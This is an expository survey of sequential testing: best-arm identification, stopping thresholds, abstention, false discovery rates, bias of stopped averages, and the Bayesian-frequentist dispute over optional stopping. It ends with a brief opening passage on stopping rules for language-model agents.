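A learner that tests a single claim needs only a rule for when to reject it. To find the best of several options, a learner must also decide what to observe and what to answer at the end. This problem is called best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines. Each draw shows one random result from one option, and the best option is the one with the highest mean.

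### Sampling, stopping and answering

Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, divide a learner's strategy into three parts:

- the sampling rule chooses the option for draw t from the record F_{t−1};
- the stopping rule is a stopping time τ;
- the final answer depends only on what the learner knows at τ.

The promise is that, whatever the true means,

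P(the learner stops and its answer is wrong) ≤ δ.

*Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (2026) states it in this form. A learner that never stops satisfies this guarantee, so Garivier and Kaufmann also require the learner to stop with probability 1. They assume one option is strictly the best, because otherwise there is no right answer.

### When the evidence is enough

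Their stopping rule uses the generalised likelihood ratio. For two options A and B, with A ahead so far, the learner finds the means that make the data most probable if A is at least as good as B, and then the means that do so if B is at least as good as A. The statistic Z is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. For normal data with variance 1, t draws split equally and an observed gap d between the averages,

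Z = t d²/8,

which is half the squared z-statistic. With more than two options, the learner compares the leader with each rival and stops when the smallest of these statistics passes a threshold.

A constant threshold does not work here either. If the options are almost tied, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that Z is nearly certain to pass the threshold eventually, and almost half the time the wrong option will be ahead when it does. The guarantee covers every gap between the options, however small, so the threshold has to be time-uniform.

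For yes-or-no results and K options, Garivier and Kaufmann prove that a threshold of ln(2t(K − 1)/δ) is high enough. In *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals*, Kaufmann and Koolen (2018) found thresholds that grow only like log log t. They build a mixture martingale for each option and multiply these together. In each round, any option that the learner does not draw contributes a factor of 1, so the bound holds for every sampling rule.

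Their proof also connects the stopping rule to confidence sequences. At each step, the learner keeps every combination of means that is still plausible, and it stops when the same option is best in all of them. If the true means are always in this set, the answer cannot be wrong. For best-arm identification, Kaufmann and Koolen lower the threshold further, since a mistake involves only the best option and one rival. With the lower threshold, the chance of a wrong answer is still at most δ, but the set it defines no longer has a 1 − δ chance of always containing the true means.

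As with confidence sequences, the slower growth helps only after very many draws. For two options with yes-or-no results and δ = 5 percent, even the lowered threshold stays above ln(2t/δ) until about 10¹⁷ draws.

### The fewest draws that can keep the promise

Suppose both options have normal results with variance 1, and A's mean is 0.5 higher than B's. The learner must answer A with probability at least 95 percent. Now suppose A's mean is lowered and B's raised by slightly more than 0.25 each, so that B is better. The learner may then answer A with probability at most 5 percent. It therefore needs enough data to distinguish the two cases.

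Each draw adds to the log-likelihood ratio between the worlds. When a mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 shifts by s, the average contribution is s²/2, which here is 0.25²/2, or 1/32, whichever option the learner draws. For the probability of an answer to differ between the worlds by as much as the promise requires, the average total must be at least

kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ),

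which is 0.9 × ln 19, or 2.65. The learner therefore needs at least 32 × 2.65, or about 85, draws on average.

Garivier and Kaufmann prove the general version, E[τ] ≥ T* × kl(δ, 1 − δ), where T* depends on the means. For two options with variance 1, T* is 8 divided by the squared gap between their means. With δ = 0.05, a gap of 0.05 therefore requires at least about 8,500 draws on average.

The bound also shows how to divide the draws. For two normal options with the same variance, an equal split is best. If the variances differ, *On the Complexity of A/B Testing* (Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier, 2014) shows that the draws should be proportional to the standard deviations. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, this split needs 20 percent fewer draws than an equal one when δ is small.

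### What known methods need

Many of the draws are needed because the learner doesn't know the gap. If it knew that the means differ by exactly 0.5 and only had to find out which is higher, it could take 22 draws from each option, name the one with the higher average, and be wrong 4.9 percent of the time. Wald's test would need about 21 draws in total on average, ignoring overshoot. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that its advantage over a fixed sample, a factor of four for small δ, disappears when the means are unknown.

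| Two options, gap 0.5, δ = 5 percent | Draws |
|---|---|
| Wald's test, gap known | 21 |
| Fixed sample, gap known | 44 |
| Lower bound, gap unknown | 85 |
| Normal mixture tuned to this gap | about 120 |
| Robbins's test of 1970 | about 250 |
| Kaufmann and Koolen's threshold for normal data | about 480 |

The last three figures are the points at which the statistic would reach its threshold if the observed gap were always 0.5. The guarantee holds for all three methods, whatever the gap. The mixture does best here because its tuning suits this gap, and it would lose some of that advantage at other gaps.

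For small δ, the bound is close to what a learner can achieve. Robbins's test, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe, needs three times the lower bound at δ = 5 percent but only 27 percent more than the bound at one in ten billion. Garivier and Kaufmann prove that their method, Track-and-Stop, matches the bound as δ approaches zero, for any number of options. It estimates the means, calculates the proportions of draws that would be best if the estimates were right, and draws whichever option is furthest behind its share. It also forces a draw from any option it has drawn fewer than about √t times, because a bad start could otherwise make it stop drawing a good option permanently.

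In a test at δ = 10 percent on four options with success rates of 50, 45, 43 and 40 percent, the method took about 4,000 draws on average, compared with 8,400 and 9,600 for two older methods. The lower bound is about 1,740. The 4,000 figure is consistent with a threshold of ln((ln t + 1)/δ), which the paper recommends based on simulations but says theory does not yet allow. With the paper's proven threshold, the method would need roughly 13,000 draws.

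Researchers are still working on sharper bounds for ordinary values of δ. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves two conjectures from 2016 for normal data, under which the number of samples needed also depends on how the gaps between many options are spread over different scales.

### Giving up at a deadline

The number of draws needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a near tie can require more draws than any budget allows. A learner that has not stopped by its deadline can abstain for good. This preserves the error guarantee, because abstaining cannot add wrong answers. Naming the current leader at the deadline would break the guarantee, because in a near tie the leader is wrong almost half the time.

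In the fixed-budget version of the problem, the learner must answer after a set number of draws and tries to minimize its error probability. *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification* (2026) proves that with three or more options this version has no counterpart to T*. No single method can achieve the best possible error rate on every set of means, whereas Track-and-Stop does achieve the best possible number of draws on every set in the limit of small δ.

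### Wrong answers and the share of answers that are wrong

The promise limits the probability that the learner answers and is wrong. Someone who receives an answer wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, which is a different probability:

P(wrong, given an answer) = P(answers and is wrong) / P(answers).

If the learner answers in every run, the share of runs that end in a wrong answer equals the share of answers that are wrong. If it answers in only 10 percent of runs, a 5 percent limit on the share of runs that end in a wrong answer allows half of its answers to be wrong.

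This can happen with a sound method. Suppose the two options are almost tied and the learner uses the mixture from the table, with a deadline too early for the tiny gap to matter. By Ville's inequality, it answers in at most 10 percent of runs. By symmetry, about half of those answers are wrong, even though the method meets its 5 percent guarantee.

The simplest reply is to report how often the learner answers. Dividing δ by that rate gives a limit on the share of its answers that are wrong. For example, if δ is 5 percent and the learner answers half the time, the limit is 10 percent. But the rate depends on the unknown gap, so an operator can estimate it only by running the learner many times on similar problems.

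With many problems, a learner can instead control the false discovery rate, here the expected share of given answers that are wrong (counted as zero if it gives none). The e-BH procedure does this with e-values. Suppose there are m problems, each with one possible answer and an e-value for the null hypothesis that this answer is wrong. The learner finds the largest k for which at least k e-values are

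m/(kα) or more,

and gives the k answers with the largest e-values. With 100 problems and α = 5 percent, it may give ten answers if ten e-values reach 200, but a lone answer needs an e-value of 2,000.

Each wrong answer adds 1/k to the share. Its e-value E is at least m/(kα), so 1/k is at most αE/m. The expected value of E is at most 1 when the answer is wrong, and there are at most m such problems, so the expected share is at most α. The problems need not be independent.

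If the e-values come from e-processes, the learner may stop at any time. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) uses this to choose draws adaptively across many hypotheses. However, each e-process must be valid in the joint record of all the problems, because a stopping rule may depend on all of them. *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* (2025) notes that researchers usually build e-processes that are valid only in the record of a single problem, and gives a causal condition under which these are also valid in the joint record.

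With a single problem, the share of wrong answers is either 0 or 1, so its expected value is the probability of answering wrongly. Controlling the false discovery rate then adds nothing to the original guarantee.

### Using a prior

A prior makes it possible to limit abstentions as well. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) assumes that the means come from known normal distributions. Averaged over these distributions, the learner may answer wrongly with probability at most δ and abstain with probability at most a. It therefore answers at least 1 − a of the time, and at most δ/(1 − a) of its answers are wrong, which is 6.25 percent when δ is 5 percent and a is 20 percent.

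Near ties determine the average number of draws. Halving a small gap between the options' means quadruples the draws needed but makes the problem only about half as likely, so the average is infinite if the learner must keep the original guarantee at every gap. Abstaining on the smallest gaps makes it finite. For two options with variance 1 whose means come from standard normal distributions, a learner that abstains 10 percent of the time can skip gaps up to 0.18. Reducing abstentions to 1 percent lowers that threshold to 0.018 and, for very small δ, requires nearly 12 times as many draws on average.

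Their method samples all the options in rounds of growing size until one has a clear lead, then confirms it with a fresh batch of draws. If the problem looks too hard or the confirmation fails, the method returns its current candidate with probability δ/(a + δ) and abstains otherwise. By design, these guesses use up part of the error allowance. The guarantee is an average over the prior, and answers are much less reliable than that average when the best options are nearly tied.

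The benefit of abstaining is even clearer with a fixed budget. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) shows that if a learner must answer every time, its average error falls no faster than one over the square root of the budget, so halving the error takes about four times as many draws. If the learner may abstain on any fixed share of problems, however small, the error falls exponentially, and doubling a large budget roughly squares the error. Abstaining helps here because the average includes problems where the best options are nearly tied. For one fixed set of means with a single best option, the error already falls exponentially without abstentions, and allowing them at the end does not improve the leading rate.

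### Why the average at the stopping time is biased

A correct answer can still come with a misleading estimate. Suppose the learner flips a fair coin until the first head and reports the proportion of heads. It reports 1 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, 1/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The average report is ln 2, or about 0.69, although the true probability of heads is 1/2.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, use this example and give a general formula. If N is the number of draws from an option when the learner stops, and N has a finite, positive mean, then

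bias of the average = −Cov(average, N)/E[N].

The total has no such bias, since the expected number of heads is 1, half the expected number of flips. The average is too high because short runs have high averages and count as much as long ones.

The confidence sequence is still valid when the learner stops at the first head. With the equal-weight mixture from earlier sections, a head on the first flip gives an average of 1 and a 95 percent interval from 0.025 to 1. If the coin is fair, the interval at the stopping time excludes one half only if the first head takes 12 flips or more, which has a probability of 1 in 2,048. Coverage requires only that the interval contain the true value, even if the average is well above or below it.

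Shin and colleagues separate three sources of bias:

- Stopping sooner when results are high makes the average too high. This includes stopping when the average first crosses any upper limit set in advance, provided the learner is certain to cross it.
- Drawing more often from options that have done well makes an option's average too low. A bad start leads to fewer draws and stays on the record, while a good start gets diluted.
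- Choosing the option with the highest average makes the reported average too high. With one draw from each of two identical standard normal options, the higher result averages 0.56.

Best-arm identification can involve all three, so the overall bias can go either way. For one well-known method, lil'UCB, Shin and colleagues prove that the chosen option's average is biased upward. They warn that an earlier result, which showed a negative bias for a fixed option at a fixed time, could falsely reassure practitioners, because the chosen option may do worse in use than its test results suggested.

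The bias can be large. If a continuous process stops when it reaches a straight line with starting height b, the bias is 1/b, provided the line rises no faster than the true mean. The straight-line boundary aimed at 100 observations in the section on confidence sequences has b = 13.7, so if the true mean is 0.2, the average at the crossing is about 0.27, more than a third too high.

### An opponent that learns from the tests

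Everything so far assumes that an option's mean stays the same while the learner tests it. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (Lyu and Xu, 2026) drops that assumption. A player tries strategies in practice games, then either selects one for the next game or abstains. The opponent sees the same games and may fix its weaknesses. In one example, two sides take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and the side that removes the last stone wins. A strategy that relies on the opponent's mistakes works less often as the opponent learns.

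A selection is wrong if the selected strategy's chance of winning the next game has fallen below a target q. The player must select wrongly with probability at most ε. If some strategy starts far enough above the target and does not weaken too fast, the player must also select correctly within N games with probability at least 1 − ε. The first requirement has the same form as the promise about wrong answers, and a player that always abstains meets it but fails the second.

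Lyu and Xu prove that no stopping rule based only on the shared history can meet both requirements. The opponent can work out when such a rule will stop and weaken the strategy just after the last practice game. More practice games do not help, because none of them shows the strategy's value after practice ends.

The remedy is to stop at a time that depends on a private random number. The opponent could still weaken the strategy after any given game, so the player must select immediately after that game with probability at most ε. To select within N games with probability 1 − ε, the player therefore needs N to be at least (1 − ε)/ε, even if the player wins every game. That minimum is 19 games at ε = 5 percent and 999 at 0.1 percent.

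Their method draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and compares it with a running total of evidence that can rise by at most ε per game. If the strategy starts Δ above the target, the number of games needed is of the order

q(1 − q)/(εΔ²).

Against an opponent that never changes, ln(1/ε) would replace 1/ε. With q = 0.6, Δ = 0.2 and ε = 5 percent, the expression with 1/ε gives 120 and the one with ln(1/ε) gives 18, apart from constant factors. The strategy's advantage must also last for a number of games of that order. If the opponent can wear it down much faster, no procedure can meet both requirements.

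## Whether the stopping rule matters to the evidence: Bayesian and frequentist views

The guarantees in the earlier sections describe how often a learner goes wrong over all the records it might have seen. But the learner sees only one record, and a reader may want to know what that record shows. Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether the reader also needs to know why the learner stopped.

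### Nine heads and three tails

Suppose a coin has landed heads nine times and tails three times. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and the alternative is that it favours heads. Lindley and Phillips's *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (1976) uses this example to show that the p-value depends on when the experimenter planned to stop.

If the plan was to flip 12 times, the results at least as favourable to heads are those with 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads. For a fair coin their total probability is

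(220 + 66 + 12 + 1)/4096 = 0.073.

If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the results at least as favourable are those with nine or more heads before that tail. This happens when the first 11 flips include at most two tails, which has probability

(1 + 11 + 55)/2048 = 0.033.

At the 5 percent level, the same flips are significant under the second plan but not under the first. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a p-value includes the probabilities of results that did not occur, and the plan determines which results were possible. Ten heads and two tails was possible only if the plan was to flip 12 times, and ten heads and three tails only if the plan was to stop at the third tail. Nobody can calculate the p-value without knowing why the experimenter stopped flipping.

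Now let θ be the coin's probability of heads. The probability of the actual result is

220 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if the plan was 12 flips, and
55 θ⁹(1 − θ)³ if it was to stop at the third tail.

The second number is smaller because the last flip must be a tail under that plan. Statisticians call such a formula the likelihood when they treat it as a function of θ with the data held fixed. The two likelihoods are proportional, so the ratio of the likelihoods of any two values of θ is the same under both plans. Under either plan, the result is 4.46 times as probable with θ = 0.7 as with a fair coin.

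### The likelihood principle

According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence that an experiment gives about θ is in the likelihood, and multiplying the likelihood by a constant does not change that evidence. L. J. Savage defended the principle at a London meeting in 1959, recorded in Savage, Bartlett and colleagues' *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962). He derived it from Bayes's theorem, which multiplies the prior probability of each θ by its likelihood and then rescales the results to add up to 1, so constants such as 220 and 55 cancel. With equal prior weight on every θ from 0 to 1, the posterior probability that θ is at most one half is therefore 4.6 percent under both plans. Lindley (2000), in *The philosophy of statistics*, also derives the principle from the basic role of probability.

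Savage gave the example of a sample of 100 flies, six of them with red eyes. The experimenter may have planned to count 100 flies, planned to stop at the sixth red-eyed one, or stopped when he felt he had enough to overthrow a popular theory that about 1 percent of flies have red eyes. Savage held that the six flies in 100 mean the same in every case. Under standard methods, the unbiased estimate of the frequency depends on the stopping rule. It is 6/100 if the experimenter planned to count 100 flies and 5/99 if he planned to stop at the sixth red-eyed one.

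Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018) give the general argument in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*. If the stopping rule uses only the record so far, the flips determine whether the learner has stopped. Given the flips, the fact that it stopped has probability 1 under every hypothesis, so it adds no further evidence. Stopping at random also adds no evidence, provided the chance of stopping, given the flips, is the same under every hypothesis.

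The argument fails if the stopping rule uses information that is not in the record. Suppose a learner flips three heads, peeks at the next flip, sees a tail, and stops without recording it. This outcome has probability θ³(1 − θ) rather than θ³, so the stop itself is evidence about the coin. Savage accepted this limit when discussing children whom doctors observe until their parents withdraw them from a clinic. In principle he would ignore the reasons for withdrawal, but he admitted that in practice the timing may be related to a child's prognosis.

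Savage learned the idea that the stopping rule is irrelevant to the evidence from the British statistician George Barnard in 1952, and at first thought it a scandal that anyone in the profession could propose it. Barnard argued that the design of a sequential experiment is what the experimenter intended, which nobody else can see. Savage was never comfortable with this argument and relied on Bayes's theorem instead. In 1963 he and two psychologists, Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman, told researchers that they could properly collect data until they had proved their point or run out of time, money or patience. Hendriksen and colleagues credit a later book by James Berger and Robert Wolpert with a more general account of how the likelihood principle makes the stopping rule irrelevant.

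In 1962, Allan Birnbaum offered a proof that needs no prior and starts from two principles that many frequentists accepted. Under the conditionality principle, if a random draw decides which of two experiments to run, only the chosen experiment matters to the evidence. Under the sufficiency principle, a summary may leave out any detail whose probability, given the summary, is the same for every θ.

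Suppose a separate fair coin chooses between the two plans, and the result is nine heads and three tails. The probability that the plan was 12 flips is then 220/275, or 80 percent, whatever the value of θ. Because this probability doesn't depend on θ, a summary of the data can leave out the plan, and under the sufficiency principle the result carries the same evidence under both plans. Under the conditionality principle, choosing the plan at random doesn't change the evidence, so the same conclusion applies to an experimenter who simply picked one.

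The philosopher Deborah Mayo disputes this proof. The sufficiency step uses the result's probabilities in the combined experiment, whereas conditionality requires its probabilities in the experiment that the learner actually ran. She argues that a frequentist can accept both principles without having to apply them together in this way.

### Can a Bayesian be misled for certain?

Frequentists object that the principle ignores how easily a method can mislead. At the London meeting, Peter Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule, but he counted this against Bayesian methods. If someone deliberately stopped when the data had moved far enough from a hypothesis, he said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". Mayo develops this view under the name "error statistics". On her account, data support a claim only if the method would probably have shown the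 claim to be false if it were false. A learner that flips a coin until the p-value falls to 5 percent will eventually reach that level even if the coin is fair, so reaching it does not test whether the coin is fair.

Armitage asked whether a determined experimenter could mislead a Bayesian in the same way. Savage replied with the example of an urn that holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. He draws balls, replacing each one, until the likelihood ratio in favour of mostly red exceeds 10. After r red and b black draws, the ratio is 3^(r−b), so he must draw three more reds than blacks, which gives a ratio of 27. If the urn is mostly black, the chance that he ever reaches that ratio is only 1/27. More generally, Ville's inequality implies that for any two simple hypotheses, the chance that the likelihood ratio ever reaches c in favour of the false one is at most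 1/c.

Armitage had a different case in mind, in which the data are normal with variance 1 and unknown mean μ, and the Bayesian uses a flat prior, which treats all values of μ alike. The 95 percent credible interval, which contains μ with a posterior probability of 95 percent, is then the sample mean plus or minus 1.96/√n, the same as the ordinary confidence interval. If μ is zero, the law of the iterated logarithm implies that the interval will exclude zero at some point with probability 1. In the earlier table of looks, this happens to 53 percent of learners within 1,000 looks.

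This can also happen when the prior is an ordinary probability distribution, such as a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The credible interval then excludes zero once the sum of the observations exceeds 1.96√(n + 1) in absolute value, which is also certain to happen eventually if μ is zero. A learner can therefore keep sampling until the interval excludes the true value.

Bayesians reply that this prior gives the exact value zero a probability of zero. Whenever the learner stops, the interval has a 95 percent posterior probability of containing μ. Averaging over all the records that could arise gives 95 percent again, so if μ really comes from the prior, 95 percent of the final intervals will contain it, whatever the stopping rule. Intervals miss μ much more than 5 percent of the time when μ is very close to zero, but such values are rare under the prior.

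Savage gave the same reply for a Bayesian with a broad prior centred on zero who wants to know whether μ is positive. If μ is negative, the probability that an experimenter can ever raise the odds of "positive" tenfold is at most a tenth, averaged over the negative values in the prior. Savage conceded that a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed if μ is only slightly negative, but the Bayesian was very sure at the outset that μ was not so close to zero.

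### A prior that takes zero seriously

Someone who thinks μ may be exactly zero should give that value some prior probability. Suppose zero gets probability one half, and a standard normal distribution spreads the other half over the remaining values. The posterior odds against zero then equal the wealth of the normal mixture from the section on confidence sequences, with ρ = 1. If μ is zero, the probability that these odds ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 5 percent, however long the learner continues. Odds of 20 to 1 require a z-statistic of 3.27 after 100 observations and 3.90 after 10,000.

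By this measure, a result that is just significant at the 5 percent level can favour the null hypothesis. With a z-statistic of 1.96, the odds are 1.7 to 1 against the null after 10 observations, 1.5 to 1 in favour of it after 100, and nearly 15 to 1 in favour after 10,000.

David Cox objected at the London meeting that the prior had partly determined the conclusion in advance. After 10,000 observations, a z-statistic of 1.96 means that the sample mean is about 0.02. A standard normal prior puts only 1.6 percent of its probability within 0.02 of zero, so an effect that small is very unlikely under the prior. Cox wanted to know whether the data were consistent with zero, and he thought the Bayesian had answered a different question. Savage agreed that this kind of prior often misrepresents what people believe, but he didn't agree that the remedy was a method that conflicts with every possible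 prior.

I. J. Good, a Bayesian, accepted part of Cox's point. He thought a smooth prior might suit an experiment of moderate size but not an enormous one, where people could come to believe in a very small effect. He advised imagining extreme results in advance, asking what one would conclude from them, and working back to a prior that would give those conclusions. That prior should then work for experiments of every size, though he admitted it might be very hard to find.

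### Reasoning to a foregone conclusion

In *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) ask when an investigator can design an experiment that is certain to lower the probability of a hypothesis. They give conditions under which this is impossible, and the core of their argument uses the optional stopping theorem.

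For someone who believes the prior, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. Because it stays between 0 and 1, its average at any stopping time equals the prior probability. A probability that starts at 30 percent must average 30 percent when the learner stops, so no stopping rule can guarantee that it ends lower. Ville's inequality also limits how often an experimenter can raise it to a given level. If it starts at 5 percent, the chance that it ever reaches 50 percent is at most one in ten.

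This average is taken under the investigator's own prior, and others may disagree. Suppose the investigator has a standard normal prior and an onlooker is certain that μ is exactly zero. The onlooker expects that the investigator, with enough persistence, will become 97.5 percent sure that μ is positive. The investigator considers this outcome far from certain. An onlooker with a normal prior, even one with a different mean or width, would agree that it is not certain.

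Kadane and colleagues use an improper prior, one whose total is infinite, to show that their results depend on countable additivity. Countable additivity is the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate cases add up to the probability that one of them occurs. A flat prior over all values of μ breaks this rule if we treat it as a probability, because it gives every bounded range probability zero. After a single observation, whatever its value, the range from −1 to 1 has a positive probability. The hypothesis that μ lies outside that range therefore starts at probability 1 and is certain to fall.

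### Three senses of surviving optional stopping

Hendriksen and colleagues found that people mean three different things when they say Bayesian methods can handle optional stopping (stopping when the results look good). All three concern the Bayes factor, which is the data's average probability under the alternative hypothesis divided by their average probability under the null, with both averages weighted by the priors.

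- **Independence of the stopping rule:** the same data give the same Bayes factor, whatever made the learner stop.
- **Calibration:** among experiments that end with a Bayes factor of c, the result is c times as probable under the alternative as under the null hypothesis.
- **Control of false alarms:** under the null hypothesis, the Bayes factor ever reaches 1/α with probability at most α.

Savage's urn illustrates calibration. If the urn is mostly red, he is certain to reach a likelihood ratio of 27, and if it is mostly black, he reaches it one time in 27. If the two kinds of urn are equally common, mostly red urns therefore outnumber mostly black ones by 27 to 1 among the experiments that end at 27, matching the likelihood ratio. In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder demonstrated the same property by simulating 20,000 experiments under each hypothesis, stopping each one when the odds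 reached 10 to 1 either way or after 25 observations. Among experiments that ended with the same odds, the two hypotheses occurred in roughly that ratio.

None of this holds if the priors depend on the stopping rule. If the null hypothesis is composite, the Bayes factor limits false alarms only on average over the prior within the null hypothesis. Polson and colleagues stress that a guarantee for every distribution in the null hypothesis is strictly stronger.

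A small example shows how large the difference can be. Let the null hypothesis be that heads has probability 0.5 or 0.9, with prior weights of 99 and 1 percent, and let the alternative be 0.8. After eight heads in a row, the Bayes factor is

0.8⁸/(0.99 × 0.5⁸ + 0.01 × 0.9⁸) = 20.5,

so a learner with a threshold of 20 rejects the null hypothesis. A coin with a 0.9 chance of heads starts with eight heads 43 percent of the time, although the null hypothesis is true of it. The average false alarm rate is still at most 5 percent because the prior gives this coin so little weight. The poorest-gambler method from earlier sections avoids the problem. The gambler who bets against 0.9 would have only 0.39 after the eight heads, so the learner would not reject.

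### Priors that nobody quite believes

Calibration on average over a prior is reassuring only if the prior describes what one expects to find. In *One Probability, Two Roles*, Lu (2026) distinguishes the probabilities a forecaster uses to form beliefs from those that govern the data. If the two differ, the forecaster's beliefs can be consistent with one another and still be unreliable.

They often do differ in practice, according to *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017). Researchers commonly use default priors, which they choose for mathematical convenience or good general behaviour. De Heide and Grünwald divide these priors into four types.

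| Type | Kind of prior | Example | With optional stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Matches a symmetry that both hypotheses share | 1/σ for an unknown standard deviation σ | Calibrated for every σ |
| I | Proper (its total is 1) and fixed in advance | Cauchy prior on the size of an effect | Calibrated only on average over the prior |
| II | Proper, but depends on the design | Common default prior in regression | No single prior to average over |
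| III | Changes with the stopping rule or is improper without a suitable symmetry | Jeffreys' prior for a coin flipped until a set number of tails | Evidence depends on the stopping rule |

The Cauchy distribution is a bell curve with very heavy tails. As a standard prior for a new fertiliser's effect on maize height in metres, it gives a probability of more than one in twenty that the fertiliser adds at least six metres. De Heide and Grünwald simulated a more ordinary true effect, with wheat averaging 1 metre tall under the null hypothesis and 1.3 metres under the alternative. With a fixed sample size, the Bayes factors were only slightly off. When sampling stopped at odds of 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, the odds at an early stop considerably overstated how much more often such results came from the alternative.

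An effect this small seldom produces strong evidence within 25 observations, so a larger share of the apparently strong results comes from the null hypothesis. The limit on false alarms still holds in this example. Under the null hypothesis, the t-test's only unknown quantity is σ, and the 1/σ prior makes the test scale-invariant. Calibration for every σ also requires that the stopping rule not depend on the scale of the observations, for the reason given in the section on finer records.

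Priors that depend on the design cause a more basic problem. Suppose a researcher plans to grow 40 pots of wheat at different doses of fertiliser and looks at the results after 23. The usual default prior for regression depends on the doses, so the prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40. De Heide and Grünwald see no convincing reason to choose either prior.

With Jeffreys' prior, a Bayesian analysis of the coin with nine heads and three tails also depends on the stopping rule. If 12 flips were planned, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1/2), and the posterior mean of θ is 0.731. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, the prior is proportional to θ^(−1/2)(1 − θ)^(−1), and the posterior mean is 0.760. The same flips therefore give two different posteriors, which violates the likelihood principle.

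De Heide and Grünwald used a bet to test whether people believe this prior. With 12 planned flips, the prior makes a θ within 0.01 of 0 or 1 about ten times as probable as a θ within 0.01 of one half. Anyone who believes it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if θ is that close to 0 or 1 and loses 100 cents if θ is that close to one half. They offered this bet to several Bayesians who were willing to use the prior for testing, and most declined.

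A fully subjective Bayesian, whose prior expresses real beliefs, does not have these problems. But de Heide and Grünwald point out that Bruno de Finetti and Savage, the founders of that school, both warned that such beliefs are vague. De Finetti wanted to know how small changes to the prior affect the conclusion. In the simulations, optional stopping made the conclusions more sensitive to such changes.

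### Where e-processes stand

A gambler who bet that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 has 4.46 after nine heads and three tails, whichever plan she followed. If the coin is fair, her expected wealth when she stops is 1 under either plan. Her chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent under both plans, and also under one she made up along the way. For two simple hypotheses, her wealth therefore both satisfies the likelihood principle and has a frequentist guarantee.

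Her final wealth of 4.46 gives less apparent evidence than the planned tests. Its reciprocal, 0.22, is a valid p-value at any stopping time, but it is much weaker than 0.073 or 0.033. If she stopped at the third tail, her wealth just before it was 7.44, and using that value instead lowers the p-value to 0.13 or less. In return, the method protects her against false alarms from repeated looks at the data. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, simulated a study with no real effect and 100 looks. Their e-value method gave a false alarm in 2.2 percent of runs, compared with 37.6 percent for ordinary p-values.

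Not all e-values follow the likelihood principle. Someone who knows that flipping will stop at the third tail can buy a ticket that pays 30.6 if at least nine heads come first. A price of 1 is fair because the ticket wins with probability 0.033 if the coin is fair. With 12 planned flips, a ticket at the same price pays 13.7 for nine or more heads. The payoffs are the reciprocals of the two p-values, and only 30.6 exceeds the threshold of 20.

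Every such bet is a likelihood ratio, so a believer in the likelihood principle would ask what alternative it represents. For the ticket that pays 30.6, the alternative is a coin that behaves like a fair one but always gives at least nine heads before the third tail. No coin with a constant probability of heads makes the observed result more than 4.8 times as probable as a fair coin does (the maximum is at θ = 0.75). On this view, a p-value of 0.033 greatly overstates the evidence for a biased coin. A frequentist can answer that the ticket was fair and that the test based on it rejects a fair coin only 3.3 percent of the time.

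The two sides also disagree about the earlier case in which wealth peaks at 100 and then falls to 3. The test still rejects the null hypothesis, but under the likelihood principle the evidence is now 3, regardless of the peak.

A Bayesian and a frequentist may set different thresholds even when they agree on the likelihood ratio. Polson and colleagues derive the threshold from prior probabilities and the losses from each kind of error. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable and a false alarm is five times as bad as a missed effect, the Bayesian should reject the null hypothesis at a ratio of 5. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of a false alarm to 20 percent, but it gives no reason to prefer that threshold. A frequentist who requires a 5 percent limit would wait for a ratio of 20, whatever the losses.

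Hendriksen and colleagues think the choice of guarantee should depend on what is at stake. In exploratory work, independence from the stopping rule and calibration over the prior may be enough. For a trial that decides whether a drug reaches the market, they want false alarms controlled under every distribution in the null hypothesis, because few researchers fully believe their priors. Savage would have rejected error rates as the measure of evidence in both cases, because they depend on results that did not occur.

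By the time of the London meeting, Barnard held a position between the two. He still thought the stopping rule was irrelevant when the learner chooses among specified hypotheses, but he thought it mattered when the question is whether the data agree with a single hypothesis. His example was someone who tests for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. Barnard would judge this result by how long it took, and would call the evidence very weak if it took very long. Savage replied that the alternative was specified well enough, since extrasensory perception would presumably raise the average score slightly above chance. A gambler betting against chance also needs an alternative of some kind, because she has to decide which results to bet on.

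## Stopping rules for language models and their evaluation

A language model that works through a problem in writing needs a rule for when to stop, and the people who test it need a rule for when to stop testing. In 2026, several groups applied the theory from the earlier sections to these problems or proposed rules with a different kind of guarantee.

### How agents judge when to give up

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching a web shop or typing commands into a terminal. In *Agentic Abstention*, Luo, Wen and Wang tested 13 such systems on more than 28,000 tasks in shopping, terminal work and question answering. Some tasks are impossible, for example because the shop doesn't stock the product, and this may become clear only after the agent has searched.

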